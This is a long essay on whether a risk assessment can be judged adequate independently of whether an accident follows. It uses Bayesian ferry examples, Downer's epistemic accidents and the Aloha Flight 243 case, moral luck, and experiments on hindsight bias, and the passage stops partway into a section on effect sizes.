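# Telling adequate from inadequate risk assessment, in advance and in hindsight

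## What makes a risk assessment adequate

A risk assessment is a reasoned judgement of what could go wrong with a system, how likely that is and how bad it would be. Airlines, nuclear operators and chemical companies assess risks before they put a system into use, and AI developers have begun to do the same. When an accident follows, inquiries and the press usually call the assessment inadequate. Some sociologists and philosophers of technology object that this verdict relies on the accident, and that the same assessment would have been considered sound if nothing had happened.

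Two imaginary ferry companies run ships built by the same yard to the same plans. They also hold the same risk assessment, word for word, in which engineers put the chance of a fatal hull failure at 1 in 10,000 a year. One ship sinks in its first year, and investigators who go through its assessment line by line find assumptions that nobody had tested. The other ship stays in service, and nobody re-examines its assessment. But both assessments contain the same untested assumptions, so if the reasoning in one was inadequate, the reasoning in the other was too.

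*The Ethics of Belief*, an 1877 essay by the mathematician W. K. Clifford, describes a shipowner who sends an old emigrant ship to sea. He has doubts about the ship, talks himself out of them by dwelling on the voyages it has survived, and collects the insurance when it sinks. Clifford holds him guilty of the deaths. Clifford then changes the story so that the ship arrives safely, and holds the owner just as guilty, saying he "would only have been not found out". Clifford judges the owner by whether he had a right to his belief on the evidence before him, which does not depend on what happened to the ship.

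### Risk assessments and safety cases

In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) reduce a risk analysis to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does. The analyst answers with a list of scenarios, each with its probability and the damage it would do, and Kaplan and Garrick define the risk as the whole list. They reject the common shorthand "probability times consequence" because it would equate a rare catastrophe with a frequent nuisance.

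They also argue that risk depends on who is looking. When some people in Los Angeles put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox, he would have said it was safe to reach in, while anyone who knew about the snake would have said it was very dangerous. The professional definition in the *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* (Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2018) includes the same qualification. It describes risk assessment as a systematic process to understand, express and evaluate risk "with the available knowledge". An assessor can therefore go wrong by reasoning badly from what she knows or by failing to find out what she could have known, but she can also avoid both mistakes and still be unaware of a danger.

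A safety case goes a step further than a risk assessment. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The British Ministry of Defence, whose guidance appears in ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), wants the argument to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, who propose the method for the most capable general-purpose AI models, divide a safety case into four components:

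- the objectives that the system must meet to count as safe enough;
- the arguments that it meets them;
- the evidence for those arguments;
- the scope within which all of this holds.

In one illustration, the developer considers a system's risk unacceptable if the chance that it causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths is 1 in 10 million or more per year. The developer bears the burden of proof, and reviewers should treat the system as unsafe until the developer's argument convinces them.

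Aven and colleagues define "safe" as "without unacceptable risk", and Kaplan and Garrick add that nobody can call a risk acceptable in isolation, since that depends on the benefits and the alternatives. Similarly, an assessment is adequate if it is good enough to base the decision on, and how good it must be depends on the decision. If the ferry company would sail at any risk below 1 in 1,000, an estimate of 1 in 10,000 can be too low by a factor of five without changing the decision. If its limit is 1 in 5,000, the same error sends a ship to sea that should have stayed in port. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) use "adequate" in much the same way for scientific theories. They describe Newtonian mechanics as adequate for many purposes, though strictly incorrect, but inadequate for the orbits of electrons.

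### Accurate, justified, compliant

People who call an assessment inadequate may have any of three complaints in mind.

They may mean that it was not *accurate*, because the stated risk was far from the true risk. Kaplan and Garrick distrust the idea of an absolute risk, which in their view always turns out to be somebody else's perceived risk. But they offer a workable substitute, which is how often each scenario would occur if the same course of action were taken a great many times. That frequency is a definite number even if nobody ever runs the trial, and an accurate assessment comes close to it. Nobody can determine the frequency from a single ship, which either sinks or does not.

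They may mean that the assessment was not *justified*, that is, it was unreasonable given the evidence the assessors had or should have sought. Without "should have sought", Clifford's shipowner could defend himself by pointing out that he never had the ship inspected. Justification depends on evidence, but Kaplan and Garrick hold that two rational people with exactly the same information must arrive at the same assessment. Real experts rarely have exactly the same information, so they can honestly disagree, but that does not make every answer justified. This is also roughly the legal standard. Roese and Vohs (2012) point out in *Hindsight Bias* that in many countries courts may judge a defendant only by what he or she could reasonably have known when acting.

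Or they may mean that it was not *compliant* with the rules and standards in force at the time. Compliance is the easiest of the three to check but the least closely tied to safety. According to Buhl and colleagues, safety cases spread partly because of this weak link to safety. In energy, petrochemicals and transport, assurance had traditionally meant following specific design rules. After accidents in the 1960s to 1980s, critics argued that these rules gave developers no reason to examine the safety of their systems as a whole. A safety case has to end in a claim about outcomes, not just a claim that the developer followed the standard.

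The sunken ferry shows that an assessment can meet one standard and fail another. Suppose that her welds were brittle and that the true chance of hull failure was 1 in 100 a year, which made the assessment inaccurate by a factor of 100. Suppose also that the engineers carried out the visual hull inspection that the rules required, so the assessment was compliant. Whether it was justified depends on the evidence available to the engineers. If no test at the time could have revealed the brittleness, they had good grounds for their false belief, and the sinking was what the sociologist John Downer calls an epistemic accident. If the crew had reported cracks and the engineers never looked into them, the belief was already unjustified when they signed the assessment.

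Other combinations are possible. If an engineer copies "1 in 10,000" from another ship's file without going aboard, and the figure happens to be right, the assessment is accurate but unjustified. An engineer who replaces the prescribed visual inspection with a better ultrasonic survey, without asking the regulator, has a justified assessment that breaks the rules.

### Good and bad assessments, good and bad outcomes

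For now, a sound assessment means an accurate one, and a flawed assessment means one that badly understates the risk. Either kind can precede an accident or a year without one, which gives four combinations.

A sound assessment followed by a year without an accident is the ordinary case, and nobody studies it. A sound assessment can also precede an accident, because an event correctly given a 1 in 10,000 chance does sometimes happen. After an accident, most people expect an inquiry to find a flawed assessment. Hardly anyone notices a flawed assessment followed by a year without an accident, such as the surviving sister ship's. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, remark that we do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into policy decisions that turn out well. Most of the flawed assessments the public hears about are therefore ones that an accident exposed,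 which makes flaws and accidents look more closely linked than they are.

### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Someone who looks back at an assessment after an accident is exposed to two distortions. Writers on the subject often run them together.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after learning that an event happened, that it was more predictable than it was. Roese and Vohs give the example of a voter who in August 2008 puts Barack Obama's chance of winning the presidency at 60% and after the election believes that it had been at least 80%. They distinguish three levels. People misremember their own forecast ("I said it would happen"), they come to see the event as inevitable ("it had to happen"), and they credit themselves with foresight ("I knew it would happen").

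Outcome bias is the tendency to rate the quality of a decision by its result, even when the judge knows everything the decision-maker knew. A judge can have this bias without being mistaken about the odds. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), in *Looking back on the London Olympics*, distinguish it from hindsight bias using the case of a risky operation in which the patient dies. An observer with hindsight bias exaggerates how foreseeable the death was, while one with outcome bias thinks worse of the decision to operate, or of the surgeon, because the patient died.

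In the ferry inquiry, hindsight bias would lead an investigator to say that a few rust stains in an old photograph were an obvious warning. With outcome bias, she could agree that the stains meant nothing to a competent engineer at the time and still mark down the decision to sail. Hindsight bias distorts her finding about what the engineers could have known, while outcome bias can distort her verdict even if that finding is sound, so a reader of her report should check for each separately. Baron and Hershey thought one bias could also lead to the other, with an exaggerated sense of predictability producing a harsher verdict. Blank and colleagues looked for that link in people's views of the decision to award London the 2012 Games and found separate effects instead.

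A fair judge can take outcomes into account. Roese and Vohs see nothing wrong with hindsight when people apply it to present and future choices. For example, an investigator who learns from a wreck that the welds were brittle should have the sister ship taken out of the water the same day. Baron and Hershey also allow outcomes to count in judging past decisions when the judge does not know everything the decider knew. Someone who knows only that a space shuttle was lost can reasonably start from the hypothesis that somebody decided badly. They compare this to drawing cards from a pack, which is informative about the pack's make-up only if you don't already know it. An unfamiliar risk assessment is like an unknown pack, and probability theory can be used to calculate how much one outcome should change your view of it.

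### How much an accident proves

Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. Applied to assessments, it reads:

P(flawed | accident) = P(accident | flawed) × P(flawed) ÷ P(accident)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose that 10% of assessments are flawed, and that the yearly chance of an accident is 1 in 100 under a flawed assessment and 1 in 10,000 under a sound one. Suppose also that all the assessments look alike from outside and give the risk as 1 in 10,000. On average, a million ships, each with its own assessment, would then have the following results in one year.

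| | Accident | No accident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound assessment | 90 | 899,910 | 900,000 |
| Flawed assessment | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |
| Total | 1,090 | 998,910 | 1,000,000 |

An accident is strong evidence that a ship's risk assessment was flawed. Of the 1,090 ships that have an accident, 1,000 had a flawed assessment, so the chance of a flaw rises from 10% to about 92%. A year without an accident is almost no evidence that the assessment was accurate. Of the 998,910 ships that have no accident, 99,000 had a flawed assessment, so the chance of a flaw falls only to about 9.9%. In fact, 99% of the ships with flawed assessments have no accident that year.

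Each further quiet year lowers the chance of a flaw only slightly. If nothing about the ship changes and each year is independent of the last, ten quiet years bring that chance down to about 9.1%, and halving the original chance takes some 75. It would take around 460 quiet years to cancel the effect of a single accident. A fleet of several hundred ships under one shared assessment gathers that much experience in a year, but a single ship never will. The past voyages that reassured Clifford's owner therefore gave him very little reason for comfort. The same arithmetic limits a proposal of Kaplan and Garrick. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American assessment of nuclear accidents, had worried about scenarios its analysts had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick answer that the analyst can add a line for "other" scenarios and use Bayes' theorem to estimate its probability from the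 fact that none has yet occurred. The method is valid, but when the scenarios are rare and the years of operation few, the estimate will depend mostly on what the analyst believed beforehand.

The table also shows how to read an assessment before anything has happened. In total 1,090 ships in a million have an accident, or about 1 in 900, although every assessment says 1 in 10,000. Ord and colleagues put this in general form. An expert's figure is the chance of catastrophe *given that the argument is sound*, and the full chance is

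P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where X is the catastrophe and A is the statement that the argument is sound. In their example a report puts the risk at one in a billion. If the argument has one chance in a thousand of being flawed, and a flawed argument leaves one chance in a thousand of catastrophe, the true figure is just over one in a million. Should the catastrophe happen, a flaw in the argument is then by far the likelier explanation.

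The 10% in the ferry example is an assumption, and nobody has good statistics on it. Ord and colleagues cite a model estimating that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny of the best, and they regard this as a lower bound on the rate of serious error. They also cite a sample in which roughly 11% of the statistical results in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were wrong, mostly through rounding and transcription. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) suggests something like a 1-in-10 or 1-in-100 chance of error for the safety assessment of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva.

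The result depends heavily on the assumed share of flawed assessments. If only 1% are flawed, an accident raises the chance that the assessment was flawed to about 50%. If 0.1% are, it raises the chance to about 9%. The result also depends on how much risk the flaw hides. If a flaw only doubled the yearly chance of an accident, one accident would raise the original 10% to just 18%. Under all of these figures, a year without an accident is almost no evidence either way, because accidents are rare in any given year whether the assessment is adequate or flawed.

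All of this concerns accuracy. Suppose that a careful reviewer could have found the flaw at the time in half of the flawed assessments, that nobody could have found it in the other half, and that both halves carry the same yearly risk of 1 in 100. The 1,090 accidents then divide into 500 with a findable flaw, 500 with an unfindable one and 90 that were bad luck. The assessment behind any one of them was very probably inaccurate, yet in 590 of the 1,090 cases, or 54%, there was no flaw that anyone could have found. An accident raises the probability of a findable flaw from 5% to 46%, but it raises the probability of an unfindable flaw by the same amount, so the two remain equally likely. To judge which is more likely, an investigator needs to know which tests existed, what the crew had reported, and what the engineers did about it.

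## The argument that sound and unsound assessments look alike until one fails

An investigator who asks what engineers did about the warnings before an accident assumes there were warnings. Sociologists of technology have become less sure of that. In the 1970s, Barry Turner held that people overlook clear danger signs before a disaster. Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that in some accidents nobody can recognise the signs until afterwards. John Downer has argued since 2010 that an accident can also follow from a technical belief that was false but reasonable. In that case, even a very careful engineer might have had nothing to notice.

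### Turner's missed warnings

Engineers did almost all the research on technological disasters until the late 1970s, according to Downer's *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010). Turner, a British sociologist, read official inquiry reports and noticed that warnings had gone unheeded before the disasters. At Aberfan in Wales, for instance, where a colliery waste tip slid onto a school in 1966, local people had complained about the tip for years. Turner called such disasters failures of foresight. If he is right, an unsound assessment is visibly different from a sound one before anything happens, and the question is why nobody acts on the difference. Most later accident researchers tried to answer that question. Diane Vaughan, for example, argued that organisations gradually come to accept warning signs as normal.

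An inquiry starts from a disaster and works backwards, which makes it hard to tell a warning from a coincidence. Suppose rust stains appear in the records of 80% of ferries that sink and 70% of ferries that don't. Most inquiries into sinkings would find a rust stain that nobody had followed up, yet a stain raises the odds of sinking by only about a seventh. To show that a sign was a warning, Turner would have needed to know how often the same sign appeared without a disaster following, and inquiry reports rarely contain that information.

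### Perrow's normal accidents

Perrow, an American sociologist, developed his theory from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Moisture from a blocked filter tripped some valves, which cut off the flow of cold water into the cooling system. The backup valves were closed, and a tag hanging from a switch covered the light that would have shown this. Then a relief valve stuck, but its indicator light wrongly showed that it had worked. The operators could not tell what state the reactor was in, and part of its core melted.

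Faults like these, such as stuck valves and failed bulbs, occur in every plant, and engineers reasonably treat any particular combination of them as too unlikely to plan for. But a reactor has an enormous number of possible combinations. If a billion independent combinations could each cause an accident, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring during the plant's life, the chance that at least one occurs is about 63%. The resulting accident will almost certainly never happen in the same way again.

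Perrow expects such accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a *complex* system, the parts affect each other in unfamiliar ways that operators cannot easily see. In a *tightly coupled* system, one event leads to the next so quickly and automatically that nobody has time to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since the collapse of its sociology department would not bring down its physics department. An assembly line is tightly coupled but simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled.

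After the accident, an investigator can point to the closed valves as a warning. The day before, they were one small fault among many, and an engineer who shut down the reactor for every fault of that size would never run it. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, Perrow therefore called the usual remedies of better training, better equipment and modified designs "useful, if minor, steps".

Hopkins (1999), in *The limits of normal accident theory*, argues that the theory applies to very few accidents, that its concepts are too poorly defined to determine which ones, and that it is wrong in some crucial respects. He also argues that later attempts to extend the theory with ideas about power and interest groups actually replace it. In a 2001 article, he argues that bad management explains even Three Mile Island.

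Downer accepts that the theory is narrow. Perrow himself used "normal" to mean inevitable, not common, and did not count the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl as normal accidents. Downer answers the criticism about vague concepts by arguing that a category can be real even if people disagree about which cases belong in it. That is a fair defence of the theory, but it doesn't help anyone judge a particular assessment. An operator who has just had an accident will want to call it normal, and on Hopkins's account the theory gives an investigator no firm way to disagree.

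Perrow kept Turner's view of a large class of accidents. If a single part fails and the damage spreads predictably, he calls it a component failure accident and holds that rigorous testing and inspection would have prevented it. Downer thinks this is a mistake.

### Downer's argument about tests

Downer (2019), in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*, uses the example of a common soil bacterium that a German company altered in the 1990s to turn plant waste into alcohol, leaving a sludge that farmers could spread as fertiliser. The US Environmental Protection Agency's initial tests, as Downer describes them, used sterile soil. Researchers in Oregon then added the sludge to soil with its usual micro-organisms, and the wheat growing in it died within two weeks. The bacterium did its harm by interacting with those organisms, which were absent from the agency's sterile soil. How close the agency came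 to allowing field trials is disputed, and the lead researcher withdrew her claim that it had formally approved them.

The general argument has four steps:

1. A test has to simplify. Testers can control only a finite number of conditions, while the number that might affect the result has no limit.
2. Testers therefore need a theory of which conditions matter, for example that soil organisms don't.
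3. That theory rests on earlier tests, which also simplified.
4. If the theory is wrong, the designers may build the error into the system and the testers may build the same error into the test, which the system then passes.

Downer concludes that no procedure can infallibly separate errors from non-errors before a failure occurs. He draws on three sociologists of science for this.

Harry Collins contributed the *experimenter's regress* to this argument. Around 1970 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves, and other laboratories built detectors and found none. To decide whose detector worked, physicists needed to know whether detectable waves were reaching the Earth, but they needed a working detector to find out. The philosopher Allan Franklin objected that physicists can escape this circle by calibrating the instrument with an artificial signal of known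 size. Collins answered that calibration assumes that the artificial signal resembles the real one. It does, but physicists can have good evidence for the resemblance even if they cannot prove it.

Trevor Pinch made a similar point about technology. An engineer who relies on a test has to judge that the test resembles actual use in the ways that matter. Tests bring engineers "closer to the real world", as Pinch puts it, "but not all the way".

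The philosophical basis for this argument comes from David Bloor, who held that sociologists should explain true and false beliefs in the same way. Saying that engineers believed something because it was true doesn't explain their belief, since they had no access to the truth apart from their evidence. Downer applies this to aircraft and says that we should understand planes that crash the same way we understand planes that fly. He denies that engineers can directly observe the facts about whether a fuselage will hold, but not that such facts exist.

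Bloor's principle explains how the two ferry companies could sign identical assessments with equal confidence. But it is a rule about how to explain beliefs, and it doesn't imply that true and false beliefs are always equally well supported by evidence. If one engineer tests her welds and another guesses, a sociologist can explain what caused both beliefs and still report that only one engineer ran a test.

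### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

Downer's main case is a Boeing 737 flying between two Hawaiian islands on 28 April 1988. As it levelled off at 24,000 feet, about 18 feet of the cabin roof tore away and the rush of air swept a flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, out of the plane. The pilots landed on Maui with the other 94 people still on board.

Boeing's engineers had expected any rupture of the fuselage to be much smaller. They divided the skin into panels ten inches square, bordered by "tear straps" that would redirect a spreading crack. In theory, the skin would flap open around a single panel and release the pressure in a controlled way. The design allowed for a crack of 40 inches extending over two panels, because the engineers thought the worst ruptures would come from a broken engine blade flying through the cabin.

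Boeing tested whether the 737's skin would flap open when torn and how well the metal resisted fatigue, the gradual weakening that leads to cracks. For the first test, engineers drove two 15-inch blades into a fully pressurised section of fuselage. The holes were shorter than 40 inches and the skin flapped open safely. For the second, they pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage section 150,000 times. Each flight puts a plane through one such cycle, so this was twice the number of flights the 737 was designed for. No major cracks appeared.

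The plane that lost its roof had made 89,680 flights, about 60% of what the test section had survived. But it was 19 years old, it had always operated in warm, salty air, and some of its skin panels had come unglued. On early 737s, neighbouring panels overlapped by about three inches at a "lap joint", where glue was supposed to carry the load and three rows of rivets fastened the panels together. When the glue failed, salt water got in and corroded the metal, and the load shifted to the rivets. Tiny cracks then formed around many rivet holes in the same row. Engineers knew about this problem, which they call multiple site damage, but believed that no such crack could grow from an undetectable size to 40 inches between two inspections. On the Aloha plane, many short cracks joined into one long crack almost at once, and the tear straps did not stop it.

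Neither test could have revealed this, because the blade test began with a hole of the size the engineers expected, and the pressure test used a new, well-glued section in a dry laboratory. In Downer's view, the engineers had made a reasonable mistake about metal fatigue and then designed their tests around it. Their belief about cracks rested on laboratory research and decades of experience with aluminium aircraft. To represent real use fully, they would have needed to run many fuselages for decades in every climate and with every manufacturing defect.

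### What people knew about the joints

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the accident, agrees with Downer about the pressure test. In its *Safety Recommendation* (1989), a letter to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the Board thinks no cracks appeared because the glue in the test section was good to begin with. But it blames the accident mainly on Aloha's maintenance programme, which had failed to detect the damage. It also criticises the FAA for ordering only limited inspections.

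The lap joints had a long history by then. The dates below come from the NTSB's letter and the FAA's *Boeing 737-200*, the regulator's account of the accident and its lessons.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1970 | First report of corrosion in the lap joints of planes in service |
| 1972 | Boeing stops using the glued joint on new 737s and tells airlines to inspect the old ones for corrosion |
| 1974 | Boeing adds fatigue cracks to the inspection, although nobody has yet seen one in service |
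| 1984 | Aloha reports the first fatigue crack in service |
| August 1987 | Boeing issues an alert that calls for inspection of all the lap joints |
| October 1987 | Boeing finds multiple site cracking while fatigue-testing the rear part of a 737 fuselage |
| Autumn 1987 | The FAA orders inspections, but only along one line of joints on each side |
| November 1987 | Boeing examines Aloha's fleet at the airline's request and reports that its most-flown planes are in deteriorated condition |
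| April 1988 | The roof tears off along a joint that Boeing's alert covered and the FAA's order did not |

Aloha had also found a 7.5-inch crack on another of its 737s, in the same joint that later failed on Flight 243. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988), Aloha officials blamed that crack on corrosion and said the airline had repaired it.

Some of the judgements in this history date from before the accident, although investigators who already knew which joint had failed put much of it together and could have picked out the signs that fitted. In 1974, when there were no cracks to explain, Boeing's engineers warned that prolonged flying with unglued areas would lead to fatigue cracks. Their 1987 test also produced multiple site cracking six months before the roof came off. That result is hard to reconcile with Downer's statement that in each of Boeing's tests, including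 one on an old airframe, the plane performed just as the calculations predicted.

Boeing and the FAA each inspected Aloha in the last months before the accident. Boeing's team started with the planes, saw that they were in poor condition, and then read the paperwork to find out why. It told Aloha that the airline urgently needed a structures engineer. A month later the FAA's team looked mainly at manuals and records, and none of its findings concerned the structure of the planes. Neither team knew that an accident was coming, but only Boeing's recognised the problem. The difference between the two assessments was visible in advance to people who looked at the planes, although Boeing shared its findings only with Aloha, and the FAA's inspector never saw them.

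Aloha's inspection schedule was compliant and had FAA approval, but it was hard to justify. Aloha did a major inspection every 15,000 flight hours, which looks more cautious than the 20,000 Boeing recommended, but its flights were so short that its planes made about twice as many per hour as Boeing had assumed. As a result, they made about one and a half times as many flights between inspections as Boeing intended. Fatigue in a pressurised fuselage depends mainly on the number of flights, and engineers had already based the original pressure test on this fact.

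The inspectors had little training. One who examined the joints had received two hours of formal instruction in finding hidden cracks, and the inspector who carried out the first FAA-ordered check on the accident plane could not say what signs of corrosion he should look for. After the accident, investigators found bulging skin and popped rivets on almost every 737 in the fleet.

The Board split 4 to 1 on its verdict, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Probers Blame Aloha Airline in Fatal Accident* (1989). The dissenter, Joseph Nall, thought the whole airline system shared responsibility for failing to deal with ageing planes. Aloha's president insisted that the airline had fully complied with the FAA's requirements, that there was substantial evidence that nobody could have detected the cracks, and that other airlines had since found similar cracks in their own old 737s. The FAA's later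 analysis contradicts him about whether some of the cracks were detectable. Mechanics had repaired one joint on the plane a few months before the accident, and it still contained cracks that the required electrical inspection could have detected at the time.

Downer knows about the criticism of Aloha's maintenance but gives it little weight. He remarks that American accident reports conventionally assign blame, that any airline looks messy when examined closely, and that the report led to few if any sanctions. The point about messiness is serious, because nobody examined every other airline as closely. But it does not explain why Boeing's evaluation singled out Aloha's high-cycle planes before the accident.

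I would separate two beliefs that people held about the plane.

 

Boeing and the FAA believed that a cracked skin would flap open safely. This belief comes closest to what Downer has in mind, and according to the FAA, several tests and the record of the fleet had seemed to confirm it. But there were reasons to doubt it. Boeing had left the skin out of a special inspection programme for older planes because it thought any damage would be obvious, while other manufacturers included theirs. In 1981 a 737 had also broken up in the air over Taiwan after corrosion weakened its lower fuselage. The belief that Aloha's inspections would catch cracks in time had much less support, and it was unjustified by the end of 1987 at the latest, when Boeing told the airline about the state of its planes.

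### Fallible methods can still be useful

Downer says his thesis would hold even if Aloha were a bad example. He argues that if some accidents result from false beliefs, and even the best-founded beliefs are uncertain, then epistemic accidents must exist. This does not strictly follow, because both premises could be true even if every accident happened to come from a careless belief. But Downer is almost certainly right that epistemic accidents exist, because engineers rely on so many well-founded beliefs that it would be astonishing if none of the false ones ever caused an accident. We cannot tell from this argument whether epistemic accidents make up 1% of accidents or 50%.

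It also doesn't show that sound and flawed assessments are indistinguishable in advance. Suppose reviewers examine the million ferry assessments from the previous section, of which 10% are flawed. They object to 60% of the flawed assessments and, wrongly, to 10% of the sound ones. Of the 150,000 assessments they object to, 60,000 are flawed, so an objection raises the chance of a flaw from 10% to 40%. If they don't object, the chance falls to 4.7%. It would take about 80 years without an accident to lower the chance that much. These figures are invented, but they show that reviewers who make many mistakes can still learn a lot about which assessments are flawed before any ship sails.

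Downer presents the bacterium as a case of unrepresentative testing, which it was, but the Oregon researchers exposed the error with a better test and without any disaster. They only had to suspect that living soil might behave differently from sterile soil, which they could do without an infallible procedure.

Downer's definition of an epistemic accident also requires that people can tell reasonable grounds from unreasonable ones in advance, because an accident counts as epistemic only if there were reasonable grounds for the false belief. If nobody could do this without knowing the outcome, the category would be empty or would include everything. On his argument, then, reviewers can learn only a limited amount about an assessment's accuracy in advance, but they can still recognise when it is unjustified.

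Downer expects epistemic accidents to be more common in innovative systems, because their designers have less experience with them. A plane with panels made of a new composite material deserves more suspicion than one with aluminium panels, even if both have passed the same tests. Epistemic accidents are also likely to recur until somebody finds the error. In 1954 a de Havilland Comet airliner was lost to metal fatigue. Because investigators could not establish the cause from wreckage at the bottom of the sea, a second Comet was lost the same way within four months. Once they understood the cause, nobody could reasonably repeat the mistake. Similarly, Downer says that if regulators ignored soil organisms again after the case of the bacterium and a disaster followed, it would not be an epistemic accident.

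His own conclusions are more modest than the slogan that assessments look alike until one fails. He writes that epistemic accidents may be few, that many and perhaps most accidents result from organisational errors, and that some claims to knowledge are better than others. In his 2019 chapter he adds that people can greatly reduce the number of accidents but never eliminate them. He also predicts that companies will call their accidents epistemic to escape blame, and admits he has no simple rule for telling when they are right.

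Downer's argument is strongest against claims of extreme safety. In the ferry example, an assessment that passes review still has a 4.7% chance of a flaw, which puts the ship's actual risk at about 1 in 1,800 a year instead of the stated 1 in 10,000. That may be good enough for a ferry. But if engineers claim a risk of one in a billion, as in the example from Ord and colleagues, the chance of a flaw that raises it to 1 in 100 must be below 1 in 10 million, or the flaw will add more risk than the engineers stated. No review of tests and models could justify that much confidence. In *Rational Accidents*, Downer (2024) directs his argument at technologies that need such near-perfect reliability, and he treats airliners as an exception that other industries cannot easily copy.

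### Moral luck

The reasoning above treats an accident as evidence of what the assessment was like beforehand. In 1976, the philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel asked, in two papers called *Moral Luck*, whether an outcome can also partly determine whether a choice was justified.

Williams imagines a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who leaves his family to paint in Tahiti. The painter cannot know beforehand whether he can become a great artist. Williams thinks that only success could justify his choice, so any justification must come in retrospect. Whether failure would count against him depends on its cause. He would have been wrong to go if he reached Tahiti and turned out to have no talent, but if an injury on the way stopped him from ever painting, his project would remain untried. Even if he succeeded, his family might have just as much reason to complain.

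On this view, a ferry sinking because of brittle welds would discredit the assessment of its hull, even if nobody could have tested the welds, but a ferry sinking because another ship rammed it would not. This is natural if "discredit" means showing that the assessment was inaccurate, but much less plausible if it means showing that the assessment was unjustified. The painter stakes his choice on a talent that only painting can reveal, and the people he wrongs have no say in it. An engineer, by contrast, is supposed to justify the risk to passengers before they board.

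Nagel's examples are closer to safety engineering. In one, two lorry drivers neglect to have their brakes checked. A child runs into the road in front of the first driver, who cannot stop in time and kills the child. The second gets home without incident. Most people blame the first driver far more, although both were equally negligent. Most people also believe that nobody should be blamed for what they cannot control. Nagel thinks that these two convictions really conflict and that neither is easy to give up. But he doesn't say that the death made the driver negligent. A driver who had taken every precaution would feel terrible about the child but would have no negligence to reproach himself for.

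The usual reply is that outcomes matter only as evidence. Norvin Richards argued in 1986 that we seldom know how careless people were, and that the harm they cause helps to reveal it. We don't usually know that the two drivers were equally negligent, so a fatal accident is some reason to suspect that one of them was worse. If we knew for certain that they were, that reason would disappear. Baron and Hershey make the same point with their comparison to a pack of cards.

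Clifford would have sided with Richards, because he found the shipowner equally guilty whether or not the ship came home. People can still feel that the unlucky driver deserves more blame without changing their view of the assessment. The quality of an inspection depends on what the inspectors did, even if blame and compensation depend on the harm done.

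## Experiments on people who judge a decision after learning its outcome

In Nagel's example, two lorry drivers are equally careless, but only one kills a child. Since the 1960s, psychologists have run experiments that also keep the conduct the same and vary the outcome. They write a story about one decision, give it two or more endings, hand out the versions at random and compare people's answers. Because the versions differ only in the ending, a consistent difference between the groups' answers must come from the ending.

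### Fischhoff's war in Nepal

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff reported the best-known early experiments in *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* (1975). He had already summarised them in *Hindsight* (1974), a report for the US Navy's research office. Participants read a short passage about the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and fought on ground that suited their raids. The British troops suffered from heat and cold, and their officers learned caution only after several defeats.

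One group read nothing more. Four other groups each read a different ending to the war: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace treaty or a stalemate without one. The British actually won, so Fischhoff had misinformed three of the four groups. Everyone then estimated how likely each of the four outcomes had been and rated how much each fact in the passage mattered.

People who had read an ending, true or false, thought it had been more likely than the uninformed group did. On average, reading an ending roughly doubled the odds they gave it, though almost nobody rated it 100% likely. The ending also changed which facts seemed important. Uninformed readers paid little attention to the heat and cold, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won gave them more weight than any other group.

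In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people who knew an ending to answer as they would have if they had not known it. In a third, he asked people who knew the ending to guess how readers who did not know it had answered. Both times, their answers still leaned towards the ending they knew. In a fourth study, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various events on the eve of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Weeks or months later, the same people tried to recall their estimates. They remembered their estimates as higher than they had been for events they believed had happened, and lower for events they believed had not.

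In the third and fourth experiments, Fischhoff could check participants' answers against a record of what people thought before they knew the outcome, and the answers were wrong. An investigator who says everybody must have seen an accident coming can make the same mistake. But the experiments do not show whether readers who knew the outcome were wrong about the war itself, since nobody knows what chance the Gurkhas really had. Fischhoff illustrates this with the chance of nuclear war in the 1960s. Someone can claim it was 1% or 98.6%, and the only estimate we can prove wrong is 100%.

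Fischhoff also gives an example of how people reread evidence once they know the outcome. In the spring of 1974, the Oregon State Penitentiary gave an overnight pass to Carl Bowles, a murderer who had been a model prisoner. Bowles fled, and he later kidnapped and probably murdered a couple. A local newspaper wrote that his record, "as we read it now", showed that nobody could trust him. If he had come back, the same good behaviour would presumably have looked like reform. If the warden accepts the newspaper's reading, he learns only not to give passes to prisoners who are obviously going to escape. Fischhoff thinks the better lesson is that prisoners' behaviour is hard to predict, and that the prison should design the pass programme accordingly.

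### How large the effect is

Psychologists often report the size of such an effect as Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual answers vary). If the answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.60 means that about 73% of the people who know the outcome give a higher estimate than the average person who doesn't, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

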